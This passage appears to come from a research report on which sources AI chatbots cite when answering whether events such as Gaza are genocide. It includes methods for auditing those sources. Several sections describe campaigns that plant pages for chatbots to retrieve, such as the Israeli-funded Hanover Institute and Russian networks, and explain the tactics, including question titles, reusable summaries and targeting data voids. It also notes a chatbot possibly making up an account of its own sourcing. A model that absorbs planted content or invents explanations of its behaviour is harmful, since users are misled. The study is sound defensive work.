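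Some questions about genocide resemble encyclopedia queries, such as "What is the Gaza genocide?", while others resemble news queries, such as "What did the court order in May 2026?", for which a press report or the order itself is a closer match. For "Was Srebrenica a genocide?", court judgments and decades of scholarship are also possible sources, but the question is settled enough for an encyclopedia to answer it directly. An audit that used only one of these types of question could therefore report a high or low share for Wikipedia because of which questions were chosen.

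Researchers also count links in different ways. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that Wikipedia was the most-linked site in their test, with 15.2% of the links to the top 25 sites. Those 25 sites received 23.8% of all links, so Wikipedia's share of the total was only about 3.6%. Wikipedia could still appear in a large share of answers. If one of an answer's ten links goes to Wikipedia, the answer counts as citing Wikipedia, but only a tenth of its links go there.

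### Concentration and political lean

Links to news sites go to a fairly small group of outlets. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 links from users' conversations with 12 search models between March and May 2025. About 9% of the links went to news outlets. OpenAI's models sent 67.3% of their news links to 20 outlets, including 22.8% to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. The top 20 outlets received 31.9% of the news links from Google's models and 28.5% from Perplexity's.

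Allaham and Diakopoulos measured concentration across all kinds of site using the Gini index, which is 0 if every site receives the same number of links and approaches 1 if a single site receives nearly all of them. ChatGPT scored highest, at 0.65, and Copilot lowest, at 0.49. But the four systems linked to thousands of obscure sites, and 59% of the sites they used received only one link. Government sites were prominent among the top 25, while news outlets were scarce. The researchers had removed questions that did not concern the United States, so their results do not show whether the same sites would dominate answers about Gaza.

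Chatbots that draw heavily on news agencies could be less likely to give their own verdict on whether something is genocide. Reuters and the Associated Press usually attribute accusations to whoever made them. A chatbot that writes mostly from their reports may therefore tend to say who has accused Israel of genocide, while one that writes from Wikipedia's opening sentence may state the genocide as fact. No audit has tested this difference.

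Yang also found that the chatbots cited left-leaning news outlets more often than right-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of the news links from OpenAI's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 26.3% from Google's, while right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%. The rest, at least 72.8% for each company, went to outlets in the centre. DeVerna and colleagues also found a leftward tilt in the OpenAI models' sources, and it remained when they excluded PolitiFact.

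Both studies classify an outlet's politics by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its articles on Twitter, which is an uncertain guide to its coverage of Gaza. On this measure, The Guardian counts as a centre outlet and Al Jazeera as left-leaning, but neither label shows whether an outlet calls the war genocide. Yang also had no count of the relevant articles each side published, or of the outlets that blocked the crawlers, so the tilt could come from the companies' choices, from what was available, or from both. The study does show that a chatbot's links are not a balanced sample of the American press.

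Users do not seem to correct for any of this. In 1,534 comparisons where people picked the better of two answers, Yang found no significant preference for news sources of any political lean or quality, though people tended to prefer the longer answer.

### Blocking and licensing

A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force, so each company can choose whether to comply. The BBC has enforced its restrictions and threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its work. Since Suzgun and colleagues based all their questions on BBC stories, their audit shows how much the models differed in handling one publisher.

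| Model | Answers with a BBC link | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 69.0% |

The researchers think that scraping and licensing explain much of the variation in how often chatbots link to the BBC. Chatbots from companies that respect the BBC's wishes about scraping will link to it less, however good their search is. Stanford HAI knows of no public agreement between the BBC and xAI, which makes Grok, and suggests that Grok's higher rate may reflect more aggressive crawling. A chatbot can also answer correctly without the original report. In the table, Claude never linked to the BBC but still answered nine in ten questions correctly, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere.

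In a smaller test, the British think tank IPPR compared four tools on 100 news queries. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers, but appeared in 36% of Perplexity's and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews. Google's two products may differ because publishers can block Gemini without leaving Google's ordinary search. A publisher that does this could disappear from Gemini but remain in AI Overviews. Suzgun and colleagues did find a few BBC links in Gemini's answers, though their questions were much more likely to produce them.

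The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers in the IPPR test. It was also the most common source in Gemini, at 53%, so the deal cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGPT's answers had no links to the BBC, so any outlet with at least one link ranked above it. IPPR's headline says that ChatGPT draws more on GB News and Al Jazeera than on the BBC, but GB News appeared in only 3% of answers.

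Publishers can't rely on blocking crawlers to keep their articles out of chatbot answers, or on licensing deals to get them correctly identified. In a February 2025 test described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT linked to a copy of the newspaper's article on Yahoo News. National Geographic had blocked Perplexity's crawler, but Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from the magazine's paywalled articles. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI.

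Chatbots with search can often report what paywalled articles say. When Bridgman and Owen turned search on and asked about 140 Canadian articles, the models covered the content of paywalled stories in 64% of cases and of free ones in 70%. The models could usually find the same story on a free site.

Wikipedia probably benefits from these restrictions, because its editors summarise newspaper reports that a chatbot may be unable to open, and their summaries are free. A BBC report on the UN commission's findings could therefore shape an answer through Wikipedia even if the chatbot never opened a BBC page. An experiment that blocked chatbots from using Wikipedia would help show how often this happens.

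### How links mislead, and what to log

A chatbot may write a sentence first and then link to a page that fits it. Some links don't come from retrieval, because chatbots can invent addresses for pages that don't exist. In the Columbia test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages. Grok 3 is an old model and identifying excerpts is an unusual task, so that rate isn't a reliable estimate for current chatbots.

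An investigator can check whether a chatbot retrieved the pages it links to by running the question through an API that reports the search steps, and saving the queries, results and finished answer with their timestamps. If a linked page is missing from the results, the model may have added it from memory. If the page is in the results, it was available before the model finished writing, but that does not prove it shaped the verdict.

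A link can also lead to a real page that does not support the sentence beside it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which links fully supported only 51.5% of statements. In the Columbia test, DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts. Across the six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested, how often a model gave links was not significantly related to how often it was right, but six models are too few to rule out a relation.

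The investigator should save a copy of each linked page on the day of the test, including the exact version of any Wikipedia article. Two people can then compare each claim in the answer with the saved page and mark it as supported, partly supported or unsupported. They should separately mark cases where the page attributes the charge of genocide to a source but the answer states it as fact, because a checker who looks only for the word "genocide" on the page would count the link as accurate.

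Pages that a chatbot reads but does not link to are harder to detect. Some products show a longer list of related pages beside the linked ones, but that list may include pages the model never used. An API log that lists every result and every page opened is better evidence. The log should distinguish between pages that appeared in the results, pages the system opened, pages it linked to, and outlets it named in the text. The last two can differ. Bridgman and Owen found that, with search on, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

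Asking a chatbot to name its sources changes what it shows. When Bridgman and Owen asked for sources, 74% to 97% of answers named one, depending on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave links in 14 of its roughly 6,100 answers to DeVerna and colleagues, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them in 98.3% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues, who had asked for sources. The model and the prompt both differed, so either could explain the change. To learn what ordinary users see, investigators should ask the genocide question without requesting sources, then repeat it in a new chat with the request. A chatbot's own list of what it read can't replace the log, because the model may compose that list afterwards too.

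Even when a chatbot links to every page it used, readers may not be able to tell where a page's content came from. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked the text of 19,154 linked pages with AI-detection software, which flagged about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true share could be higher, because the software misclassified none of 200 human-written test texts but missed nearly a third of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. AI-generated pages may repeat Wikipedia without credit, so it helps to search them for distinctive phrases from the relevant Wikipedia article.

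Gemini's API returned links to Google redirect addresses, which open the right page when clicked but which the Stanford researchers could not trace automatically. An investigator has to open these links by hand and record where they lead. If a product does not reveal its search results, the log should mark the unlinked pages as "unknown" rather than "none", because "none" would wrongly count as evidence that Wikipedia played no part.

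## Which sources chatbots cite on Gaza, and attempts to plant them

Two American organisations, both critical of Al Jazeera, have examined where chatbots get their information about the Israel-Hamas war. One counted links and the other asked chatbots which outlets they rely on. Both concluded that chatbots depend too heavily on Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, but neither tested whether a source had changed a chatbot's answer about genocide. Israel's government has paid for web pages that seem designed for chatbots to find.

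### The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' count

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between 1 October and 12 November 2025 (Siskind 2026, *AI-Amplified Narratives*). The questions covered the Israel-Hamas war, Russia's war in Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. For each conflict, the researchers wrote one set of neutral questions and one set slanted towards each side. They opened a new chat for each question and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources."

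Outlets that FDD calls "state-aligned" appeared in 57% of responses across the three conflicts. Siskind gives no such total for the Gaza questions alone, but Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 70% of the neutral Gaza questions and 65% of those slanted towards Israel. Turkey's Anadolu Agency appeared in answers to 37% of all the Gaza questions.

Wikipedia received the most links, 556 across the three conflicts compared with 228 for Al Jazeera, and appeared in answers to 80% of the questions. Siskind doesn't give Wikipedia's share for Gaza, but anyone could calculate it from the data FDD has published.

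The percentages for single outlets probably count the questions for which at least one of the three chatbots linked to the outlet. Siskind writes that the chatbots directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time. The memo lists 171 questions, which would produce 513 answers if all three chatbots answered each one, and 52% of 513 is 267, more than the 228 links they gave to Al Jazeera in total. Counting by question can give a much higher percentage than counting by answer. If each chatbot linked to Al Jazeera in a third of its answers, independently of the others, at least one would do so for 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the questions.

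Only three of the 56 Gaza questions mention genocide. Two ask what the allegations at the International Court of Justice are, and the third asks how Israel has responded to them. None asks whether Israel is committing genocide, and Siskind doesn't report results for the three separately, so the memo is evidence about which sources chatbots cite on the war in general.

### What "state-aligned" covers

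FDD's regional experts judged each outlet by hand. They left out the BBC, which gets public money but has editorial freedom, and included Al Jazeera because Qatar's government provides most of its funding, members of the ruling family run it and Qatar restricts its press. These facts about who controls the network are reasonable grounds for caution, especially on Qatar's own role in the war, but they don't show that a particular report is false. Siskind often uses "propaganda" and "state-aligned media" interchangeably, so a link to an accurate Al Jazeera report on the Rafah crossing would count towards the 57%.

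FDD's list also treats governments unequally. It includes the websites of the Kremlin and several Chinese embassies, but no Israeli, Ukrainian or American government sites. Congress.gov received more links than Al Jazeera but is not on the list. Siskind describes the cited propaganda as serving the interests of America's adversaries, yet the list includes outlets from Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which is a NATO member.

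FDD also has a policy aim. Siskind wants AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower and the US government to require its suppliers to show how their systems choose citations. The memo also criticises Wikipedia, mostly based on the ADL's accusations of organised editing. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but FDD chose the categories behind its headline figure, and that figure supports its recommendations.

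The instruction to cite sources probably raised the number of links. It may also have made the chatbots search when they would otherwise have answered from training, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would see Al Jazeera. When FDD used APIs instead of the public chat interfaces, Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the Gaza questions instead of 70%, and links to Anadolu on the neutral questions fell from 14 to two. Wikipedia still received the most links.

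The companies also updated their products during the six weeks of testing. In October, Claude began crediting some answers to "general knowledge" or "training data" instead of giving links. A ceasefire began in Gaza on 10 October, so the answers to questions about "today" depended on when FDD asked them.

Siskind attributes Al Jazeera's success mainly to access. Al Jazeera has more than a million free articles and doesn't block the major search crawlers, while many Western newspapers charge readers or keep AI companies out. This is plausible, given how much blocking and licensing affect which publishers chatbots cite. Siskind also credits "Generative Engine Optimization", or designing content so that AI systems use it, but offers no evidence that Al Jazeera did this. A large, free archive could produce the same result on its own.

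One of the memo's examples shows why links are weak evidence of influence. When asked which parts of Gaza Israel controlled, ChatGPT answered "more than 50%" and linked to an Al Jazeera article that gave 70% and a Palestinian site that gave 81%. Siskind presents this as a factual conflict, but "more than 50%" is compatible with both figures, and the two pages measured different things, since the higher figure included areas under displacement orders. ChatGPT didn't adopt either page's number. Siskind acknowledges that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the pages they link to, which makes it harder to argue that those pages determine the verdict.

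### Asking chatbots which outlets they rely on

The Washington Free Beacon asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok which news sources they used on the conflict. Siskind dates its article to 23 September 2025, before FDD began its own test. ChatGPT's "rough breakdown" of the past month listed Al Jazeera and Reuters as "very frequent" sources, the Associated Press and Haaretz as "frequent", and the New York Times and The Times of Israel as "occasional".

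When a chatbot lists the sources it uses most, it normally can't check the searches it has run for other users. At most, it may be able to consult the same user's earlier chats. It produces the list as it does any other answer, from associations learned in training and any pages it fetches at the time. An outlet that many people call a leading source on the Middle East could therefore top the list even if the chatbot rarely opened it. Wikipedia, the site FDD counted most often, appears in none of the lists the Free Beacon quotes, perhaps because the questions were about news outlets.

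The chatbots' explanations have the same weakness. Gemini's was that it left out pro-Israel outlets because they engage in "hasbara", a Hebrew word for public relations, "rather than journalism". Gemini may have made up this reason when the Free Beacon asked for one, and only a record of its searches could show whether it excluded those outlets. If Google's search system did apply such a rule, it would be a serious bias. The Free Beacon's method can't establish that Al Jazeera is prominent, but the claim may be right, because FDD's link counts are better evidence for it.

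The Free Beacon suggests that such sources may explain why ChatGPT considered genocide likely. ChatGPT's answer begins "If I had to pick a conclusion", so the user may have pressed for one. The Free Beacon also reports that the answer's only counterarguments were denials from Israel's government. That is a fair criticism, since historians such as Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf also reject the genocide charge.

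None of this shows that Al Jazeera caused the verdict. The Free Beacon doesn't report which pages ChatGPT used for that answer, and Amnesty International, B'Tselem and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had all published findings of genocide by then.

### Pages that chatbots are meant to find

Planting means publishing pages for chatbots to retrieve when they search the web, in order to influence their answers. It can work without changing the model. A publisher might title a page with a question people are likely to ask, such as "Is there a policy of starvation in Gaza?", so that it closely matches the search query. The page then opens with a short answer that a chatbot can easily reuse, followed by statistics and references that make it look reliable.

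The best-documented case on Gaza is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that presents itself as an American think tank. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026), published by the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, reports that the site posted more than 100 anonymous articles within a week. The American advertising agency Piro created the site as a subcontractor of Havas Media, a French company that handles much of Israel's foreign publicity. A small notice at the bottom of the site says that Piro made it for Israel's government advertising agency, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

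The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* counted 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, published on the thinktank's site between 6 and 14 August 2026. All but one of their headlines began with a question, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through AI-detection software, which rated 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. The thinktank's site published nothing more after the first press coverage of it.

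Press reports give different sums because there were two payments. 24 Kanal's *Ізраїль створив аналітичний центр для маніпуляції результатами видачі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian report based on work by the technology site 404 Media, describes a $900,000 invoice in April 2026 for developing the project and a $100,000 invoice in June for two months' work. Midlane's figure of $100,000 is probably just the later payment.

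Piro denies any deception. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that Israel had hired the agency "to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record". The Siasat Daily's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* notes that Piro's filing with the US Justice Department doesn't mention influencing AI. But Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots). The Hanover site also has a file called llms.txt, which helps AI systems read its pages. Together with the question titles, these details are strong evidence that chatbots were an intended audience.

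### What the planted pages claim

The reports are more careful than the word "propaganda" suggests. Hanover Institute's *Does Amnesty International Describe Israel's Actions as Genocide and Apartheid?* (2026) correctly answers "Yes" at the start, and its summary lists an "internal rejection" and a legal disagreement about intent. Responsible Statecraft found another report that undercuts Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu by calling the evidence that foreign money causes antisemitism at universities "weak and full of exceptions".

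The reports are slanted mostly in what they emphasise. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens with the statement that no court has reached a verdict and that there have been "zero trials and zero convictions". The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants but doesn't hold trials without the accused, so the lack of convictions is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. A chatbot that repeats the statement accurately could still leave readers thinking that judges had examined the charges and found nothing to support them.

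A Hanover Institute study (2026) found that 19 of 36 videos explaining the conflict stated at least one contested claim as fact. It counts genocide among the questions that "reasonable parties dispute". Jimmy Wales made a similar objection to Wikipedia's opening sentence. Israel paid for the institute's version of this objection, so the institute isn't an independent authority for it, though the objection may still be sound.

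On the five-step scale for chatbot answers, such pages seem more likely to move an answer from "states it as fact" to "takes no position" than to produce a denial. Any such influence would be hard to detect, because a chatbot may take no position for other reasons.

### Did the planted pages change any answers?

Several outlets tested whether chatbots used the Hanover reports. Midlane describes Novara's own test and one by the Jerusalem Post, and Ynet's *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* describes one by the Guardian. In another set of tests, ChatGPT used the reports. The Siasat Daily says Politico ran these tests, but Midlane says Piro did. Piro has a commercial interest in showing that its service works.

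| Who ran the test | Chatbots | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Questions similar to those in other tests | None used Hanover |
| Jerusalem Post | Perplexity | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Relied heavily on Hanover |
| Politico or Piro | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Neutral questions on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Both cited Hanover |
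| The Guardian | ChatGPT | About new research from the Hanover Institute | Linked to four reports and warned of a dispute over their funding |

The Guardian's question named the institute, so the result shows only that ChatGPT could find the site. The Jerusalem Post's question is almost identical to a Hanover headline, and far fewer pages directly address that question than address the genocide charge. The neutral questions provide the strongest evidence, if Politico ran those tests itself.

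None of the tests compared answers written with and without access to the Hanover pages, so they don't show that planting the pages changed any chatbot's conclusions. The published accounts also don't report a changed verdict on genocide. It was too early for Ynet's headline to call the effort a failure, because the pages were only weeks old. They could still affect later models if AI companies collect them for training, even if chatbots with search ignore them.

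### Other campaigns

Israel has also hired Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) quotes the contract as promising "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which clearly refers to chatbot answers. NoonPost dates this aim to September 2025. The $46.5 million contract is part of a wider publicity campaign, so the sum is a poor guide to how much Israel spent on influencing chatbots.

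The news site Drop Site found that Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had been "successfully trained" on material from Parscale's websites, according to Responsible Statecraft. If so, the material could influence their answers even with search off. But the chatbots may only have retrieved the pages through search, and testing them without it could help show which happened.

Russia has used similar methods. Ynet reports that in August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a research institute supposedly based in Israel. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in many languages, is older and much larger. In June 2024, the misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated stories from a different Russian network in about a third of their answers. Sankaran (2024), in *Top AI chatbots are beginning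 to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, notes that some prompts openly asked for disinformation, so the figure overstates what an ordinary user would see.

Both documented contracts to influence chatbot answers on Gaza are Israeli, but this may partly reflect American disclosure law. Firms that do publicity work in the United States for a foreign government have to register with the Justice Department and file copies of their material. A campaign run by volunteers or from another country might not leave such a record. On the pro-Palestinian side, the better-documented activity is coordinated editing of Wikipedia, which can also affect chatbot answers.

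### How chatbots handle planted falsehoods

The most careful test of whether the Pravda network had manipulated chatbots found little sign that it had. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions based on Russian disinformation in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

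All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three broad questions, on claims major news outlets had already debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if Russia had managed to "groom" the models by flooding the web, its sites would have appeared more widely. They instead attribute the links to data voids, subjects with so few reliable pages that a search finds mostly poor ones.

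But someone planting pages can take advantage of data voids, because a chatbot is most likely to use a page that has few competitors. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that the Pravda network did, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whatever the subject. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Hanover Institute, which wrote a separate page for each likely question. The Jerusalem Post's result fits the data void explanation, since "Is the IDF the most moral army?" is a narrow question and Hanover had published a page answering almost exactly that question.

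A planted page on whether Israel is committing genocide has to compete with court orders, UN reports, years of journalism and the Wikipedia article. Planted pages may have more effect on narrower questions, where the competition is much weaker. Some of these questions bear on whether Israel is committing genocide, such as how many of the dead were fighters or whether Israel deliberately withheld food.

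A later experiment was also fairly reassuring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard based 30 English questions on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots corrected that premise, and on average they debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time.

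Chatbots challenged the falsehoods more often than ordinary search engines, whose first page of relevant results sometimes contained only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers linked to state media about as often as search engines did. This weakens FDD's suggestion that chatbots are an unusual channel for state media, although FDD found cases in which ChatGPT linked to Al Mayadeen, a pro-Hezbollah outlet, when Google's top 100 results did not.

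Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions. The second point is fair, because a test built from known falsehoods is weak evidence of how often users encounter them. None of the 30 questions was about whether an event was genocide.

### A disputed label is harder to check than a false claim

NPR could score the chatbots' answers because Russia either shelled the monastery or did not. The genocide question depends on intent and the standard of proof, so a chatbot has no equivalent fact-check to retrieve. For the same reason, a researcher can't just mark "yes" or "no" as misinformation.

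Someone can therefore push a verdict in either direction using only true statements, for example by mentioning the UN commission's finding and leaving out that no court has ruled on Gaza, or the reverse. A planted page of carefully chosen facts could still sway a chatbot that rejects every invented claim about Gaza.

An investigator looking for this kind of influence should record which findings an answer includes and omits, compare them with the linked pages, and find out who paid for each unfamiliar site. In Hanover's case, the notice at the bottom of the page and the Justice Department's public register both named Israel, but a user who read only the chatbot's answer might have seen neither.

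## Telling repetition of Wikipedia from independent agreement

A chatbot and Wikipedia may both state that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza even if the chatbot never relied on Wikipedia. Both may draw on the UN commission of inquiry and the scholars who reached that conclusion, or both may have taken the phrase "Gaza genocide" from the press. The shared source is then a common cause of their agreement.

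Probability offers a precise way to put the problem. Let *M* be the model's verdict, *W* Wikipedia's wording, and *S* everything that courts, UN bodies, scholars and journalists have published. If shared sources explain all of the agreement, then

P(*M* | *W*, *S*) = P(*M* | *S*).

Once you know what the other sources published, knowing Wikipedia's wording does not help you predict the verdict any better. To check this, an investigator needs cases where either Wikipedia's wording or the other sources change, but not both.

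Such cases are rare, because Wikipedia's editors are meant to follow the sources. The editor who approved the title "Gaza genocide" in 2024 did so partly because he thought it matched the wording of the available sources. Wikipedia therefore tends to change when newspapers and scholars change their wording, and a model trained on their writing would change at about the same time.

To help tell whether a model is repeating Wikipedia or agreeing with it independently, researchers can compare older and newer models, find events where Wikipedia and the authorities differ, ask in several languages, or remove or alter the Wikipedia page. No published study appears to have used any of these tests on genocide labels to isolate Wikipedia's influence. Ulloa and colleagues came closest by asking about four atrocities in two languages each, but they compared the answers with what experts expected, not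 with Wikipedia.

### What each explanation predicts

If a model copies Wikipedia, it should change its verdict when the article changes, even if nothing else has happened, and it should repeat the article's peculiarities. If the article and a chatbot both gave the same wrong date for a court order, the court's own papers could not explain the match, because they would not contain the mistake. A newspaper might have made the mistake first, but the article's edit history shows when it appeared on Wikipedia. Matching mistakes are much better evidence of copying than matching facts, which a model could have found almost anywhere.

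If a model follows courts, UN bodies and scholars, its verdict should change after a major finding, whether or not anyone has edited Wikipedia, and its answer may include details from that finding. The November 2026 judgment against Myanmar has several that are easy to recognise. Human Rights Watch lists three genocidal acts that the judges found: killing, causing serious harm and imposing measures to prevent births. Mail & Guardian reports that the judges rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had incited private individuals to commit genocide. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) adds the court's estimate of about 10,000 deaths and its finding that soldiers had burned all or part of 392 villages. These details can show that a chatbot did not rely on Wikipedia alone, but only while the Wikipedia article lacks them.

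A model that follows press usage would tend to report who has accused Israel of genocide, as news agencies do, even if most genocide scholars were willing to call Israel's actions genocide.

All three explanations can be partly true, and the sources depend on one another. The judges in the Myanmar case drew on UN reports, so a chatbot's answer, a Wikipedia article and a court judgment could all be based on the same investigators' interviews.

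Chatbots can also agree with each other without having reached their answers independently. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and DeepSeek may have answered so similarly about the Armenian genocide because they had similar training. Likewise, when six chatbots call Gaza a genocide, their answers are not six independent opinions.

### Comparing models from before and after the rename

The timing test compares answers, with search off, from models whose training data ends before the July 2024 rename and models whose training data ends after it. If the title affects the answers, the newer models should state genocide as fact more often.

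The main difficulty is that other organizations published findings of genocide around the same time as Wikipedia's changes. Amnesty International published its finding in December 2024, five months after the rename. Only a model whose training data ends in those five months could have been trained on the new title but not on Amnesty's report. In July 2024 the article's opening sentence still attributed the charge to others, so the title alone might have had little effect even on such a model. The article later made the charge in Wikipedia's own voice, which gave models a much clearer verdict to copy. But human rights groups published new findings in the same period, and the findings of the genocide scholars' association and the UN commission may also date from then.

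Asking the same models about other events can remove part of this problem. In an invented example, an older model states genocide as fact in 20% of its answers on Gaza, and a newer one does so in 45%. On Darfur, where Wikipedia's title did not change, the figures are 60% and 75%. Since the rate also rose by 15 points on Darfur, perhaps only 10 of the 25 points on Gaza need a separate explanation. Amnesty's report could still account for those 10 points.

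The Uyghur and Rohingya cases make better comparisons. English Wikipedia's editors replaced "genocide" with "persecution" in the title of the article once called "Uyghur genocide". If newer models are more willing than older ones to assert genocide in Gaza but less willing to assert it in Xinjiang, a general change in how firmly models answer could not explain both. The title of Wikipedia's Rohingya article already contained "genocide" when the International Court of Justice ruled. If models trained after the ruling are firmer about the Rohingya than earlier ones, the title cannot be the reason.

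A model's official cut-off is also a poor guide to which version of an article it knows. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they measured perplexity, or uncertainty about the next token, on the first 512 tokens of every version. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the one whose versions the model knew best.

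Models trained on a public collection called the Pile most closely matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, which was the version in the collection. But the RedPajama models most closely matched Wikipedia as it stood in 2019, although their training data included a full copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that such gaps arise because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and because the software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly. A model with a cut-off in late 2025 might therefore most closely match an older version of the Gaza article that only reported accusations.

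*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended this method to five more models. It also tested versions of OLMo 2, an open model, on 18 facts that change over time, asking for each in three ways. Some answers were correct as of about 2023, when the training data ended, while others were years out of date. A model that is up to date on one subject may therefore be out of date on Gaza.

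An investigator could use an open model to apply the perplexity method to monthly versions of the Gaza article. The result would be less reliable than an average over thousands of articles, because a single article's perplexity can jump for trivial reasons. Even a clear result would show only which version the model predicted best, and its verdict might have come from another source.

### What happened when Full Fact published a correction

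When a model can search the web, a timing test can take days instead of years. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began such a test in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. They asked again once the article was online.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Some disappeared after publication. Several models had treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all of them later gave correct answers. Grok and one Gemini model also stopped repeating false claims about a picture of burning ambulances and about the commentator Katie Hopkins. Both referred to Full Fact's articles in their new answers, which is good evidence that the articles caused the change.

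Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of the Earth as real, while a third Gemini model and Grok used the fact check to correct themselves. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact describes no comparison group, such as similar false claims that it chose not to write about. Where an answer improved without mentioning Full Fact's article, other news sites may have published a correction around the same time, or the model may have answered differently by chance. Full Fact also gives no overall correction rate. OpenAI objected that the test used an API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images.

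The trial shows that one new page can change a chatbot's answer to a narrow factual question within days. None of the trial's questions was about whether an event was genocide. A picture of a plane window is either real or fake, and often only a few pages discuss it. An edit to the Gaza article would compete with thousands of other pages, so its effect would probably be smaller.

### Events where Wikipedia and the authorities differ

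Another test uses events whose Wikipedia title conflicts with the position of a court, a UN body or a government. If the model's answer matches that position, the model probably isn't just repeating the title. The table gives the English titles from early 2025. Editors can rename an article at any time, so the titles need checking again on the day of the test.

| Event | Wikipedia title, early 2025 | Courts, UN bodies and governments |
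|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs | Persecution of Uyghurs in China | The US government declared genocide in 2021; China denies it |
| Rohingya | Rohingya genocide | The International Court of Justice found genocide in 2026 |
| Holodomor | Holodomor | Ukraine recognises genocide; Russia denies it |
| Srebrenica | Srebrenica massacre | International courts found genocide |
| Darfur | Darfur genocide | The US government declared genocide in 2004; a UN commission found no government policy of genocide in 2005 |
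| Tigray | Tigray War | Ethiopia denies genocide; no international court has ruled |

Srebrenica is a harder test case than the title of its Wikipedia article suggests. The title uses "massacre" where the courts use "genocide", but the article reports the courts' findings and gives "Srebrenica genocide" as another name. A model that answers "genocide" could have learned this from either the article or the judgments. The comparison therefore has to include the article's opening sentence as well as its title, and keep the killings separate from the question of Serbia's responsibility for them.

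Darfur is a more useful case. A model that calls the killings genocide without qualification agrees with Wikipedia's title and the US government, while one that stresses the lack of a proven government policy is closer to the UN commission. On the Uyghurs, a model that states genocide as fact is not following the title in the table, but it may have learned the article's old title, especially if its training data contains many old copies.

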